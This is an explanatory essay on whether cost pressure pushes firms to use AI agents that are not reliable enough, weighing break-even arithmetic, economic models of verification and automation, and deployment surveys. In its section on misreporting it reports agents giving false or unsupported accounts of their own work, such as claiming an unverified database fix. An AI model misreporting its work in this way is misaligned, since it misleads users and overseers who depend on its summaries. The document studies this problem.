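# Does economic pressure push AI agents into jobs they are not reliable enough to do?

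## When an unreliable agent is worth using

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little or no human direction between steps. If a customer asks about a refund, a chatbot might explain how refunds work, while an agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues the payment and writes to the customer. Most agents today combine a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this software lets agents make plans and pursue goals with much less human oversight, and developers have built agents for work such as research, software engineering and customer service.

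The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and notes that leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of products in use, applies a more practical test, including only systems that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own from a general description of the task. Under any of these definitions, an agent can move from one step to the next without a person checking for mistakes.

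Agents make mistakes and sometimes give false accounts of their own work. A firm that knows this may still want to use one because it costs so little to run. Firms have at times automated work when the machine was barely better than the people it replaced, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation. The question is whether pressure to cut costs will lead firms to do something similar with agents, giving them work they are not reliable enough to do.

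Whether an agent is too unreliable to use depends on what happens after it makes a mistake, as well as how often it makes one. An agent that botches a third of its tasks may still be worth using if people can spot and fix its mistakes cheaply. Even a 1% error rate may be too high if nobody notices a mistake until it has done great damage.

### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Reliability here means how consistently an agent does a task correctly, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Most published tests of agents measure only the share of tasks that the agent gets right, usually on one attempt in a fixed setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four dimensions that a single accuracy figure does not show: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It draws them from how engineers in aviation, nuclear power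 and other dangerous industries judge a system.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time it is given the same task. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of repeated runs that succeed, double it, subtract one and square the result, then average over all the tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency, the maximum, and the second scores 0.04. An employer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't do this for the second because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

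Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. It is measured as accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are ordinary events, such as a web service timing out, a database returning its columns in a new order, or a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. It requires confidence that is accurate on average and that separates likely successes from likely failures, and an agent can have one without the other. If an agent claims 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

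Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how bad an agent's failures are. They describe two agents that manage files, each correct on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide rare disasters among many harmless runs.

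No current agent is accurate enough to make separate measures of reliability redundant, according to Rabanser and colleagues. An agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent and have no failures to predict, but in their tests of 15 models, two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They also concede that their measures fall short of the traditional engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of running without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Nobody has yet defined those conditions for agents, or even what counts as a failure. Any single error rate for an agent, including the one in the comparison below, therefore holds only for a particular stream of work.

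How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who sees its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system if it succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest.

### Misreporting and the cost of oversight

A person who delegates a task to an agent usually reads a summary at the end instead of watching each step. Misreporting means stating or implying something in that summary that the record of the agent's actions does not support, whether or not deception was intended. This definition combines two from recent research. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results, and found them in 37% of the reports sampled. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier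 LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's account of its work with the log of its actions, and also counts silence about unfinished work as misleading.

In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added some code and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent re-examined its routine and found that the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim that the change solved the problem was false, and only the user's test revealed that.

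Oversight cost is what a firm spends on checking an agent's work, correcting it, and keeping staff able to do both. When an agent misreports its work, checkers either trust its summary and pass work that should have failed, or go back to the record, which takes longer and raises the cost.

An agent also needs less human checking when its errors are easier to predict. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models in several set-ups on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, and measured how much of the output a person would still have to inspect to keep remaining errors to 1%. When the models gave no statement of confidence, the reviewer had to inspect everything, having no basis for choosing what to skip. When the models had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%, although the remaining errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20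 set-ups. Average accuracy was slightly lower in the second case (94.8% against 96.2%), so the saving came entirely from knowing which output to check.

### The cost comparison

If a person does a task, they are paid a wage and sometimes make an error that nobody catches. If an agent does the same task, it costs very little to run, but someone checks its output and redoes the work when they find an error. The checker still misses some errors. The following symbols cover both cases, and their values are invented and only illustrate the comparison.

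| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | wage cost of a person doing the task | $20 |
| h | the person's error rate | 2% |
| L | loss from an undetected error | $200 |
| c | cost of running the agent | $1 |
| v | cost of checking the agent's output | $5 |
| p | the agent's error rate | varies |
| d | share of the agent's errors that checking catches | 80% |
| r | cost of redoing the work after a caught error | $20 |

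The person's expected cost per task is the wage plus the expected loss from errors:

w + hL

The agent's expected cost is the cost of running and checking it, plus, for each error, either the cost of redoing the work or the loss from missing the error:

c + v + p[dr + (1 − d)L]

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the highest error rate at which the agent costs no more than the person:

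p* = (w + hL − c − v) / (dr + (1 − d)L)

In the example, the person costs $20 + 0.02 × $200, or $24. The agent costs $6 plus $56 for every error, so the break-even error rate p* is 18/56, or about 32%. The reliability threshold, the lowest reliability at which the agent is worth using, is therefore about 68%.

An agent at the threshold makes sixteen times as many errors as the person. Even after checking, about 6.4 errors per hundred tasks get through, compared with the person's two. The agent breaks even because the money it saves covers the damage from the extra errors. Being "worth using" in this sense is a much lower bar than being "as good as a person", and a firm can rationally replace an employee with an agent it knows is worse.

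The threshold p* depends on which losses L includes. It is the full-cost threshold if L includes the losses that fall on customers, workers and outsiders, and the firm's own threshold if L includes only the losses that fall on the firm. If the firm bears a quarter of each loss, L is $50 in its own accounts and its p* rises to 15/26, about 58%.

| Case | Highest acceptable error rate | Reliability threshold |
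|---|---|---|
| All losses counted, checking catches 80% of errors | 32% | 68% |
| Firm bears a quarter of each loss, checking catches 80% | 58% | 42% |
| All losses counted, checking catches 50% | 16% | 84% |
| All losses counted, no checking at all | 11.5% | 88.5% |

The quality of checking matters as much as the size of the loss. If the check still costs $5 but catches only half the errors, p* drops from 32% to about 16%. Misreporting alone can lower p* by leading checkers to pass bad work. More expensive labour raises p*, which gives the firm reason to accept a less reliable agent. If the wage and the cost of redoing the work both rise from $20 to $25, p* rises to 38%.

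Average accuracy is misleading here too, because it doesn't show which tasks an agent fails on. Suppose two agents each fail on 40% of tasks. If one fails at random, it costs $28.40 per task and the firm should keep the person. If the other always fails on the same recognisable 40%, the firm can give those tasks to the person and the rest to the agent. The firm's average cost then falls to $13.20 per task, even if it still checks everything the agent does.

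Researchers have published several similar comparisons, the simplest of which comes from OpenAI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had models attempt work tasks from 44 occupations. It then added up the cost of running the model, the cost of an expert's review, and the cost of having the expert do the task whenever the model's work was not good enough. Before review, GPT-5 looked 474 times cheaper than the expert. After one review and any redoing, it was 1.18 times cheaper. The older GPT-4o, whose work was good enough only 12.5% of the time, cost more than not using a model at all. The published figures imply a break-even success rate of about 24%, which is so low because the formula assumes that review catches every failure. It includes no loss from missed errors, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves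 out errors and review costs in the expert's own work, which favors the expert.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how large the loss from an error can be before a tool is no longer worth using. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix later. By the same calculation, the agent with a 40% error rate in the invented example is worth using if a missed error costs less than about $127. A missed error costs the firm $50 but costs everyone together $200, so using the agent benefits the firm but causes a net loss overall.

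The formula assumes that the person who redoes a task always gets it right. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), whose model comes closest to this one, allows the second attempt to fail as well. Giving that attempt the person's ordinary 2% error rate lowers p* in the example only from 32% to 30%. The formula also treats each task as separate, which is a more serious simplification. When an agent's unreviewed mistake becomes the starting point for its next action, harm grows faster than the number of errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model in which harm grows this way. In that model, it can be worthwhile to leave some actions unreviewed but not all of them, because the last ones to lose their review add the most harm.

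L is also an average, which rare disasters can dominate. Suppose that one missed error in 200 costs an extra $20,000. L then rises from $200 to $300, and p* falls to 26%. Yet if a firm tried an agent on a hundred tasks before deciding whether to use it, and the agent had a 30% error rate, the firm would have only about a 3% chance of seeing such a disaster.

### How an agent below the threshold comes into use

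A firm can use an agent that is too unreliable for the job because others bear the losses, because the firm misjudges the agent, or because its managers act against the firm's interest.

When others bear the losses, a firm can choose an agent that is worse overall without misjudging its own costs. The agent with a 40% error rate costs the firm $16.40 per task, compared with $21 for the person, so the firm saves $4.60. But the expected loss to everyone else rises by $9, from $3 to $12. The agent therefore passes the firm's test but fails the full-cost test, with a net loss of $4.40 per task.

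A firm that escapes most of the loss also has less reason to check the agent's work. When all losses are counted, checking saves more than it costs for any agent in the example with an error rate above about 3.5%. For the firm that bears a quarter of the loss, that threshold rises to about 21%. An agent with a 20% error rate is worth using with checks, at a full cost of $17.20 a task against the person's $24. But the firm would save 20 cents a task by dropping the checks, which would raise the full cost to $41 and make the agent a worse choice than the person.

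The result above follows from arithmetic, but the quarter is only a number chosen for the example. How large a share of the losses real firms escape is still an open question, and the evidence on it lies more in liability law, contracts and customer behaviour than in tests of agents. Lijo notes in passing that someone else often pays for the errors that slip through.

A firm that bears every loss can still choose badly if it misjudges the agent. If it believes that checking catches 80% of errors when the true figure is 50%, an agent with a 25% error rate will seem to cost $20 per task but actually cost $33.50. There is direct experimental evidence on such misjudgments, though much of it is small in scale. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, and 57 passed a demonstration, meaning one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included accuracy across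 repeated runs and, where it could be measured, the same output each time. One model scored 93% overall but 32% on reconciling accounts. A manager who saw only the overall score, or a lucky demonstration, would not have known about that weakness. Ahuja set the stricter standard himself, and most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so he thinks the gap is wider in practice.

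An agent's average performance overstates the reliability its users experience. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's competence to a bridge with alternate spans of two and eight metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average that the walker experiences is 6.8 metres. If the safe limit is six metres, the bridge seems safe when judged by its average span, but the walker's average is over the limit. In Gans's model, a firm that cannot tell where an agent is reliable may also use it too little, refusing it even for work that it does well.

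Overestimating an agent's reliability also weakens the checks on it. Lijo tested this by having an AI model check briefs against company filings. When the model was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so it supports the logic of the argument more than any claim about offices. A firm can test whether an agent still needs checking, but the test is laborious. Under the statistical rule Lijo uses, a firm in the invented example would need about 85 checked tasks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that checking no longer paid for itself. Even then, the result might not last. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models how firms manage such systems, assumes that reliability can drift after deployment,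 so that the same stated confidence comes to go with a higher risk of error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the firm uses one AI system to check another, the two may share blind spots, and the measured quality of checking can look steady while the true quality falls.

A firm that misjudges an agent bears the losses itself, so it has reason to withdraw the agent or check it more closely once those losses show. If the losses fall on other people instead, the firm gets no such signal.

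The remaining possibility is that the person who decides to use the agent gains while the firm loses. A manager may get credit this year for a smaller wage bill, while the errors surface later or in another department's budget. Huang and colleagues model a similar conflict with a worker in place of the manager. The worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. In their illustrative figures, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%, and the institution loses twice as much from a failure as the worker does. Delegating without checking benefits the worker whenever doing the task personally would take more than 1.4 units of effort, on a scale that runs to five, but it leaves the institution worse off at every point on that scale. This result doesn't depend on anyone being careless or misinformed, though the institution loses in a wider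 range of cases when workers overestimate the AI.

The evidence is thinner for managers themselves. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), based on a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives, 80% said their job will be at risk by the end of 2026, and 87% were willing to stake it on results from AI. Tech Observer's *CEOs fear AI failures could cost jobs* reports from the same survey that confidence in deploying agents fell from 41% to 31% over a year in which 83% planned to put agents into full production. Executives who deploy agents despite falling confidence may be acting under personal pressure. They may also have judged that an imperfect agent is still worth the money, which the cost comparison shows is possible. Dataiku has a commercial interest here, since it sells AI software. Fear for one's job can also lead to caution as well as haste. In the World Economic Forum's *CEOs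 are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), 60% of chief executives said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions.

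## The view that economic pressure pushes agents into work they cannot do reliably

In two economic models from early 2026, firms can hand too much work to machines even when they count their own costs correctly. The first explains why a firm might stop checking what its agents do, and the second why competing firms might automate more than is good for any of them. Neither proves that firms will use agents too unreliable for the job, but a simpler argument about managers gives some reason to think they will.

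### When doing the work becomes cheaper than checking it

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu built the first model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of having a machine do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking that it was done properly. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating, but verifying takes the time of experienced people, whose numbers grow slowly.

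They number tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard each is to automate, and give every task i two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, w is the wage, S is the checker's stock of experience, and t is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. That may be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, or years for a venture capital investment. Catalini, Hui and Wu treat the wait as a cost because whoever approved the work stays responsible for it while a mistake is undiscovered.

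A firm saves money by automating a task when automation costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its verification budget, B, the most it will pay to know the work is right. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Verifying costs less than the budget | Verifying costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Automating costs less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: agents do the work cheaply, but checking it costs too much |
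| **Automating costs more than the wage** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work, and checking it is affordable | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and checking it costs too much |

Suppose the wage is $20 and the verification budget is $8. A task with a difficulty of 0.6 costs $30 to automate when K is 0.02, and $10 to verify when t is 2 and S is 4. Both costs are too high, so the task falls in the Pure Tacit Zone and a person does it. If K doubles, automating the task costs $15, which is less than the wage, but verifying it still costs $10, which is over the budget. The task therefore moves into the Runaway Risk Zone.

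This would explain why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that wrote short pieces of code, all of which produce output that people can judge in seconds. Longer, higher-stakes work by agents takes more time to judge.

Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect experience to become scarcer. People learn to check work by doing it as juniors, and agents are taking over junior work. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves S, which would raise the cost of verifying in the example from $10 to $20. Firms could train people on simulated work instead, but they would have to pay for practice that used to come free with the job.

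### How much a firm chooses to check

The four zones take the verification budget as given. To explain where it comes from, Catalini, Hui and Wu have the firm choose how many agents to run and how much to spend on verifying their work. Its profit is the revenue from that work, minus the cost of verification, the cost of computing, and whatever the firm must pay when unverified work goes wrong. They then hold the number of agents fixed and look only at the verification decision, in which the firm tries to make this sum as small as possible:

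C(B) + q(1 − a)(1 − V(B))n

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | amount of work the agents do |
| B | verification budget |
| C(B) | what the firm spends on verification at that budget |
| V(B) | share of the agents' work that the budget allows the firm to verify |
| a | alignment, from 0 to 1: how closely the agents pursue what the firm wants |
| q | liability: what the firm pays for each unit of bad work that nobody verified |

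Liability here includes insurance premiums and lost reputation as well as legal penalties. The firm raises its budget until a little more verification costs as much as it saves in liability:

C′(B) = q(1 − a)n × V′(B)

The left side is the extra cost of a slightly larger budget. The right side is the liability that the larger budget avoids, and every part of it is multiplied by q. As q approaches zero, the firm's entire incentive to verify disappears, so it cuts the budget to the lowest level it can, no matter how many agents it runs or how badly they behave.

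A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. A firm's agents do 1,000 tasks, a tenth of which go wrong unless someone verifies them, and each bad result does $200 of damage. Verifying a share V of the tasks costs $10,000 × V², because verification gets harder as the firm covers more of the work.

| What the firm pays per bad result | Share of work it verifies | Bad results that get through | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone, including the firm |
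|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100% | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 | 25% | 75 | $4,375 | $15,625 |
| $10 | 5% | 95 | $975 | $19,025 |
| $0 | 0% | 100 | $0 | $20,000 |

In every row, the firm knows exactly how often its agents fail, but it checks less because someone else pays for the failures. Catalini, Hui and Wu add that one firm's verification also helps other firms by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about safety. The firm gets only part of that benefit, so it has even less reason to check as much as would be best overall.

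They think firms will keep paying experts to check the work in healthcare, financial services and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm, and will stop where the harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak.

However, this result rests on a verification decision that leaves out revenue, which in the full profit formula also depends on how much of the work the firm has verified. If customers refuse to pay for unverified work, a firm has a reason to verify it even without liability. Verification therefore collapses only if customers will pay for unverified work.

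Catalini, Hui and Wu think economic pressure will push agents into work they can't do reliably, because buyers can't reliably tell verified work from unverified work. They call the result "counterfeit utility", meaning output that passes automated tests and brings in revenue but turns out not to do what people wanted. The description fits software with a hidden security flaw well, but not a missing refund, since the customer will probably complain within days. They present this part of their argument as a sketch, and their model gives no estimate of how much real work falls into each of its zones.

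### Why competing firms automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from a different cost that a firm can ignore. Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, including at their former employer's competitors. The employer keeps everything it saves on wages but shares the lost sales with the rest of its industry.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each of N identical firms chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. This example uses their illustrative values for λ, η and the ratio of c to w, but the wage and the value of k are invented.

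| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | wage for one task | $20 |
| c | cost of having AI do the task | $6 |
| s | saving per automated task, w − c | $14 |
| λ | share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product | 0.5 |
| η | share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ | spending the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | $7 |
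| k | how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises | $20 |

A firm automates its easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to fit in. Averaged over all its tasks, automation changes the firm's profit by

sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

where ᾱ is the average share of tasks automated across the industry. If one firm raises its own α slightly, the average rises by only 1/N as much. The firm's gain from automating a little more is therefore s − ℓ/N − kα. It stops when that gain reaches zero, which gives

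each firm's choice: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms decided together, the average would rise by the full amount. The gain would be s − ℓ − kα, which gives

jointly best choice: α = (s − ℓ)/k

Both results apply only between 0 and 1, since a firm can't automate less than 0% or more than 100% of its tasks.

When there are very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm automates 14/20 of its tasks, or 70%. The share that is best for the firms together is (14 − 7)/20, or 35%, so competition doubles the amount of automation. In this example, profit per task would be about $1.23 higher than with no automation if every firm stopped at 35%, but that gain disappears if every firm goes to 70%. The workers are worse off too. Two firms would each automate 52.5% of their tasks. A monopolist would choose 35%, because all the lost sales would be its own.

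Foresight doesn't change a firm's best choice, because the formula for that choice doesn't depend on what rivals do. The firm does best to automate 70% whether or not the others hold back, so if firms agreed to stop at 35%, each would have a reason to break the agreement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a weakness in how markets work. They concede that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for the trap to show up in falling profits, and may never be if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

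The model also assumes that AI does each task as well as the worker it replaces. One extension lets AI do better, but none lets it do worse. The model therefore shows too much automation, but it doesn't show that the automated work is unreliable.

That step is to subtract the cost of errors from the saving. If the agent has the 40% error rate from the earlier comparison and the firm bears a quarter of each loss, the saving s falls from $14 to $4.60. A firm with very many competitors would still automate 4.60/20 of its tasks, or 23%, while a monopolist would automate none, because it would lose $7 in sales for every $4.60 it saved. In this case competition does lead firms to use a bad agent, one that costs everyone combined more than the person does, even before counting lost sales.

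The result reverses if firms bear every loss. The agent then costs each firm $4.40 more than a person would, so no firm uses it, however many firms compete. Competition in this model leads a firm to ignore the sales its rivals lose because of its choice, but the firm still won't use an agent that loses it money. The layoff trap therefore adds to the danger only when an agent already meets the firm's own threshold.

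Customers could weaken the effect further. In the extension where AI outperforms workers, a firm that automates more produces more and takes market share from its rivals. The same formula implies that a firm would lose market share if its agents produced less than its workers did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't explore that case, and the threat of losing market share would restrain firms only if customers noticed the difference.

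### Competition and human oversight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in one role after another. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps so far behind that they can't compete at all.

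In their account, several incentives favor AI over human workers. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a person takes years to train, so investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring. Employers must pay payroll contributions and obey minimum-wage and safety laws for human workers, but they face few equivalents for AI. Firms also stop developing human skills that they expect AI to replace, even before AI is able to do so.

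This last incentive could lead firms to use unreliable agents. If a firm stops training people for a job, those who can still do it become more expensive or make more mistakes. Either change makes hiring a person less attractive, so the firm will accept a worse agent than before.

However, Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about AI that makes better and faster decisions than people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. An agent that often fails doesn't give its owner the advantage that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Their narrower point that a firm can gain on rivals by cutting oversight, which costs money and slows the firm down, still applies to unreliable agents.

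Whether the rival gains depends on who pays for the mistakes. In the earlier comparison, dropping the checks on an agent with a 20% error rate saved money for a firm that bore a quarter of each loss, but would cost a firm that bore every loss far more than it saved. Competition would favour firms that drop the checks in the first case and firms that keep them in the second. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and offer no data on which case is more common.

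The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, more cautiously, that firms deploying AI "may face pressures to reduce their investment in safeguards" that are costly or slow to develop. Its examples are limiting a system's permissions and keeping it out of critical settings. It also says firms will probably act on a belief that early adopters gain a lasting advantage. The passage concerns AI systems escaping human control, a more extreme danger than ordinary mistakes at work, but the same safeguards would limit both. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the Report as saying that no combination of current methods eliminates ordinary failures, and that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before these failures cause harm.

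### Savings that arrive before the errors

A firm that bears every loss can still choose an agent that loses it money if the savings arrive before the losses. Suppose the firm is considering the agent with a 40% error rate. Running the agent, checking its work and redoing the failures that checking catches costs $12.40 per task, which the firm sees at once. A person's wage is $20 per task, so the agent appears to save $7.60. The errors that checking misses cost another $16 per task when they come to light, compared with $4 for the person's errors, so the agent costs $4.40 more overall.

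A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs, or who expects to move on before the errors surface, may consider only the $7.60. In this example, anyone who counts a dollar of later losses as less than about 63 cents today will choose the agent, even if they know its true error rate.

The delay is the same t that makes work expensive to verify in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Catalini, Hui and Wu imagine an investment fund whose trading agent earns steady returns while building up a hidden exposure to rare disasters. They also cite the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, where a pricing algorithm persistently overvalued the homes the company bought. Zillow carried that risk itself, so the case illustrates errors that surface late, not losses that fall on others. It also doesn't show that anyone knew about the errors and went ahead anyway.

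Competition can make managers focus even more on the short term. Suppose two firms each produce 100 units and split their market's revenue equally. If one uses AI to raise its output to 110, it takes about 52% of the revenue. Once the other does the same, each is back to half, and both have paid for the change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that better AI makes this competition worse, because each firm hopes to take more from the others while their combined revenue does not grow.

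They also cite Block, a technology company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Managers at other companies may then feel obliged to announce cuts before they know whether agents can do the work. But Dorsey's prediction isn't evidence that agents can't do it, and he had an obvious interest in presenting the cuts as foresight.

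The claim that investors reward such announcements has the least support. It is plausible because investors can easily estimate the savings on wages but cannot easily see an agent's error rate from outside the firm. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that investors will favour businesses that can grow without people, but that is different from claiming that investors pay more for a company's shares on the day it announces layoffs. Neither they nor Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure how share prices respond. Investors who expected costly errors would have reason to value the shares less.

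### What the view must show to be right

Rapid adoption of agents would not prove the view, because firms would also adopt them rapidly if they were worth using. In the running example, the disputed cases are agents with error rates between 32% and 58%, which meet the firm's own threshold but not the full-cost threshold. Proponents need to find real work where agents' error rates fall between these two thresholds.

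The range exists only if firms avoid bearing much of the damage their agents do. That depends partly on liability rules and partly on whether customers can recognise bad work and take their business elsewhere. The argument about managers can work even if firms bear all the losses, but only if errors surface too late for the managers who chose the agent to be held responsible. Anyone making that argument must also explain why owners who have paid for such errors once would let managers repeat the mistake.

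The view also depends on firms acting on modest savings. An agent that saves $4.60 on a $21 task may not seem worth the disruption when a better one could arrive within months. The history of so-so automation offers evidence on whether firms wait. Checking must also remain expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves describe tools that would condense an agent's activity into signals an expert can judge quickly, and if these tools improve as fast as agents do, work will move out of the Runaway Risk Zone.

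Finally, the view is right only if economic pressure itself changes how firms use agents. Firms that urgently need to cut costs should accept less reliable agents than similar firms without that need, or check their agents less. The strongest evidence would be firms that keep an agent in a job after learning how often it fails, and check it least where other people bear the losses. If firms that learn this usually withdraw the agent or check it more closely, even when other people would bear the losses, the view is wrong about how firms behave.

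## The view that firms hold agents back or accept only errors worth their cost

People who doubt that economic pressure will put agents in jobs they can't do reliably give two reasons. One is that firms will restrict agents until they are reliable, because failures cost money. The other is that firms will use agents that make many errors, but only where the errors cost less than the agents save. If a firm knowingly uses an agent that gets 30% of its tasks wrong, the first prediction has failed, but the second may still be correct.

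### Why failures might hold firms back

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because building useful products from a new method and reorganising work around them take much longer than inventing the method.

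Part of the delay comes from what Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap", where a system may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough for anyone to rely on it. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took over two decades because a mistake on a real road could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same gap has been a major barrier to useful agents. A wrong travel booking does much less harm than a crash, but enough that firms can't let agents learn by making mistakes with real customers.

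They admit that firms will always be tempted to give AI larger tasks with less human involvement. But they expect the added risk to deter firms, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

Firms can restrain agents without having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think requiring such approval gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers end up approving everything or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer cheaper controls, such as periodic audits, limited permissions, automatic stops and reversible actions. These controls reduce either the cost of checking or the loss from a missed error, so a firm could use a flawed agent without paying someone to inspect each task.

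Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets don't always punish carelessness. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all competed by neglecting safety, and the harm fell on workers and customers, who couldn't easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ends when regulation makes firms pay for the harm. They therefore agree with the opposing side that a firm will take too many risks if it doesn't have to pay for the losses it causes, but they disagree about how often firms avoid paying.

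Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, though they leave open what will happen to Tesla, which has also been aggressive. Four companies are a small sample. Much of the damage to Cruise also came from losing its licence, and an agent that issues refunds has no licence that a regulator could revoke.

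Cruise's punishment also didn't stop other firms' robotaxis from repeating its car's error. After a collision, a Cruise car had kept moving when it should have stopped. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months later and kept pushing it, scraping five parked vehicles. According to Bauranov, the federal incident database shows that robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years after the Cruise accident. These incidents don't establish that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

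A medical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is also mixed evidence for this view. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly where errors are dangerous. Yet hospitals were already using the tool, and errors can restrain a firm only once it knows about them.

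### What firms with working agents did in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, provide detailed evidence that firms restrict agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so each of these results rests on fewer than 86 answers.

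| Question | Result | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | At most ten in 68% of systems, fewer than five in 47% | 60 |
| How does the team evaluate the agent's output? | People 74%, another AI model 52%, fixed rules 42% (teams could choose several) | 31 |
| Who mainly uses the agent? | Employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software the rest | 67 |

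Reliability was the biggest challenge. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

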